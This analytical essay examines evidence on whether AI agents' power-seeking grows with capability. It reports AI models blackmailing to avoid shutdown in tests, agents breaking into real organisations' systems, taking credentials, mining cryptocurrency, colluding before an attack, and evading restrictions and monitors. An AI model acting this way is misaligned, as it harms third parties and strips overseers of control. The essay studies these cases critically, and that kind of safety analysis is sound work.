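The highest rates of harmful behaviour come from somewhat older models in extreme scenarios. In the tests in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, five models could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone at a fictional company, and did so in 79% to 96% of runs. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on these scenarios with later Claude models.

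OpenAI has reported a similar improvement on tasks that are difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, which resemble the office jobs with a blocked route. The test records whether a model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra is much less likely to make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access in simulated workplaces.

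Anthropic's broader tests of behaviour also do not show a rise with capability. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but was less well aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic judged its later Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8.

These comparisons are good evidence that a company can release a more capable model that behaves better. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of capability itself, because companies work on capability and behavior at the same time. OpenAI built its test after an incident in which a model overstepped its limits, so it had a strong reason to correct that fault in the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a model may be unreliable in other settings even if it showed no failures in testing.

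In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training, on 76 scenarios involving behaviour such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. Instrumental reasoning of this kind appeared in 25% of the model's responses after it had learned to imitate good answers, 38% after training on people's preferences, and 46% early in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. By the end of that stage, the figure had fallen to 12%.

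So optimising a model to solve problems doesn't steadily make it talk more about self-preservation or power. But the experiment tested written answers rather than actions. The two language models that scored the answers agreed only 55% of the time at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the model's reasoning before it answered. In preliminary tests, the rate for a larger version of the model fell by about the same number of percentage points, from 36% at the start to 22% at the end.

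The goals in a model's instructions may affect scheming more than the model's size does. In *SchemeArena* (2026), an explicit long-term goal raised scheming rates to 74–81% in four older models, with little difference between small and large ones.

### Staged scenarios and short tasks

Critics have long complained that experimenters lead models towards bad behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. A model that then disables its oversight may be following those instructions as it interprets them.

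Agents tend to seek power much less in more realistic tests. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman and colleagues, March 2026), cited by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, tested agents with realistic opportunities for self-preservation and resource acquisition. The agents rarely schemed, but they did so much more often when short additions to the prompt encouraged them to act independently. These results suggest that the wording of a prompt can matter at least as much as which model receives it.

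Models may also behave well or badly because they suspect they are being tested. In the office jobs, models clearly stated this suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 records, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In one of the scenarios that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an AI experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models did this once in 220 runs combined. Gemini also raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. The researchers warn against ranking models by such figures, because 20 runs are too few and they had refined the scenario partly on Gemini.

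*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. The reviewers rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. The reviewers doubt that anyone could responsibly run a test realistic enough to provide such grounds for the most dangerous abilities.

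The tasks are also short, which removes much of the reason to gather resources. The office jobs were limited to 30 minutes and the server tasks to 25 turns each. In the simple detour model, an agent with 30 minutes left would have to double its resources in under 15 minutes to benefit, while an agent on a 30-day project could spend nearly 15 days doubling them. The same AI model could therefore ignore extra computing power in all of these experiments and still have good reason to seek it in a longer job.

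## Incidents with AI agents in real systems

The agents in real incidents had much longer to work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models worked for about 10 to 34 hours at a time and broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Each model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

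All four models took access that nobody had given them. An agent can do this recklessly, by looking for the text without checking whose computer it is searching. If it also collected things the exercise didn't call for, such as spare accounts, money or extra running time, that would suggest it had some use for power beyond the task.

| Model | What stood in its way | What it took | How the run ended |
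|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It couldn't open an account that its plan required | Accounts, leaked credentials and entry to a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Entry to an unrelated system, and files from it | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (most aggressive of four runs) | It couldn't find the text in its target | User records from a company with a similar name | The company's system stopped responding |
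| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Control of an outside machine, more credentials and one person's data | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise. Three of the four had lost their target or failed to find the text there, much like the office agents whose official route was blocked. The models gained access to outside systems to finish the task as they understood it, but the access was useless because none of those systems could have held the text.

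Mythos 5 came closest to gathering resources for their own sake. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that would let it open an account. When this failed, it found a way to open one for free, and Anthropic's timeline shows no later attempt to get money. The instrumental margin on money was large while the model could not open an account and disappeared once it had one. An agent seeking money for general use would have had reason to keep looking.

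Two of the models were also willing to stop, which counts against the idea that they valued continued operation. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the exercise when it realised it had lost its target, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic later reran the internal research model with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Giving the office agents an approved way to report an obstacle had a similar effect.

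Much of the evidence about the models' motives comes from what they wrote while they worked, and Anthropic has already had to correct an account that relied on this too heavily. That first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered all but the Opus 4.6 incident and attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. The later assessment concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. If its written reasoning was unreliable about where it was, it could be unreliable about its goals too. The brief search for money and the attempts to quit are better evidence of motives because they are things the models did.

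The models don't seem to have weighed the gains against the drawbacks very carefully either. A reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The rule and the value of breaking it were the same in both cases. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and it suggests that the model carried on partly out of habit, rather than because the gains far outweighed the drawbacks.

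### Access and computing power the task didn't need

OpenAI's best-known incident also began with a task that the agents couldn't complete. In July 2026, during internal tests, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026), summarising OpenAI's technical report, describes a powerful agent with a great deal of time and money and an impossible task. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

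The agents' generous budget did not reduce what they could gain by breaking in, because no amount of time or money would have let them finish by permitted means. It also gave them more time to find a way to break in.

OpenAI has also described less serious cases from its internal use of agents. It paused access to one model built for long tasks after the model repeatedly got around restrictions. In one case, the model posted its results publicly on GitHub instead of in the internal chat channel it had been told to use. This was disobedient but gained it no obvious power. In another case, an agent entered other computing pods (separate work areas on a shared system) "without a good reason". The task didn't require this access, but aimless exploration would explain it at least as well as an attempt to get more computing power.

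The clearest report of an agent taking resources for a purpose unrelated to its task comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model that writes software and uses tools for other tasks. The company's firewall flagged attempts from the training servers to reach internal systems, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a setup error or an outside attacker. They then matched the times of the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code, and found that the agent's own actions had triggered them. It had used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection that allowed remote access from outside.

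Nobody had asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training the agent by reinforcement learning, but that phrase combines two different explanations. The agent may have mined because it expected the money to help with something, or it may have picked up a behaviour that did nothing for its goal. The developers don't say how many episodes involved mining or what the agent could have spent the money on. Without knowing what the money was for, we can't tell whether the instrumental margin was large, small or zero.

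ROME also fits poorly with the view that this behaviour comes with greater capability. Its developers trained it partly on examples from what they call strong teacher models, including Claude, and it was probably much less capable than the Claude models in the 2026 incidents. Those models had many hours and access to the real internet, and Anthropic reports no mining by any of them.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

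None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, perhaps mainly because the agents weren't capable of causing one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

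The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. The reviewers' judgement about capability fits what METR has seen elsewhere. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR thinks that keeping a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities these agents have shown.

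An argument that relies on agents' limited capability gets weaker as models improve, even if their goals stay the same. Suppose agents make 100 attempts a year at something catastrophic, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. They would succeed about once a century on average. Now suppose better models raise the chance to one in 100, while what the agents would gain from succeeding stays the same. They would succeed about once a year with the same number of attempts, and agents that take their chance of success into account would probably make more attempts as well.

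METR's review therefore gives a reason to expect the danger to grow with capability, but no evidence that the models' reasons for seeking power are growing, because it is about what the models can do. A model with no interest in power and a model with a strong interest in power but no chance of gaining it would both be low risk for now. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

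It's hard to say how long limited capability will keep the risk low. A year earlier, METR (2025) had agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, also partly because the model's capabilities were limited, so the argument has held through a year of rapid progress. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Once models are too capable for this argument, the case for low risk will have to rest on good evidence about their goals or on safeguards that work against such models.

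The limited evidence on propensity suggests that training matters more than capability. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the more capable Mythos 5.1. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

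### What incident reports leave out

Nobody has counted how often agents had the chance to take power and turned it down, so we can't work out how readily they take it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, so the search doesn't show that models rarely take such opportunities.

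The rate is far higher in a setting full of opportunities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. This is one of the few incidents with a published number of runs, but a run isn't the same as an opportunity. A model that took one of 1,000 useful break-ins would look the same in an incident list as a model that took the only one it found.

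The public record also depends on what companies choose to publish. METR's list includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's detailed reports on its new models and three from OpenAI. These counts don't measure how often each company's models misbehave. Thirteen of the cases involve Claude Mythos Preview and only one involves the older Opus 4.6, but this could reflect how much Anthropic wrote about each model. METR chose another 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests because they seemed the most interesting. It says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

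OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment. According to SiliconANGLE, the company treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and announced it the next day, but treated its agents' activity on a wiki as another instance of misalignment that it had already documented. OpenAI also said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways. Outside reviewers can't always publish the evidence they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

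Reported incidents can also rise because people are looking harder. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. One of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions.

Even a complete list would tend to show more incidents with stronger models, because people use them more. Suppose an old model exceeds its permissions once in 100,000 sessions and people run a million sessions, producing ten incidents. Its successor does so half as often, but people run ten million sessions, producing 50. People also trust stronger models with longer jobs, more passwords and access to more important systems. Each session offers more chances to exceed permissions, so incidents per session could rise even if the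 model had become less likely to do so at each chance.
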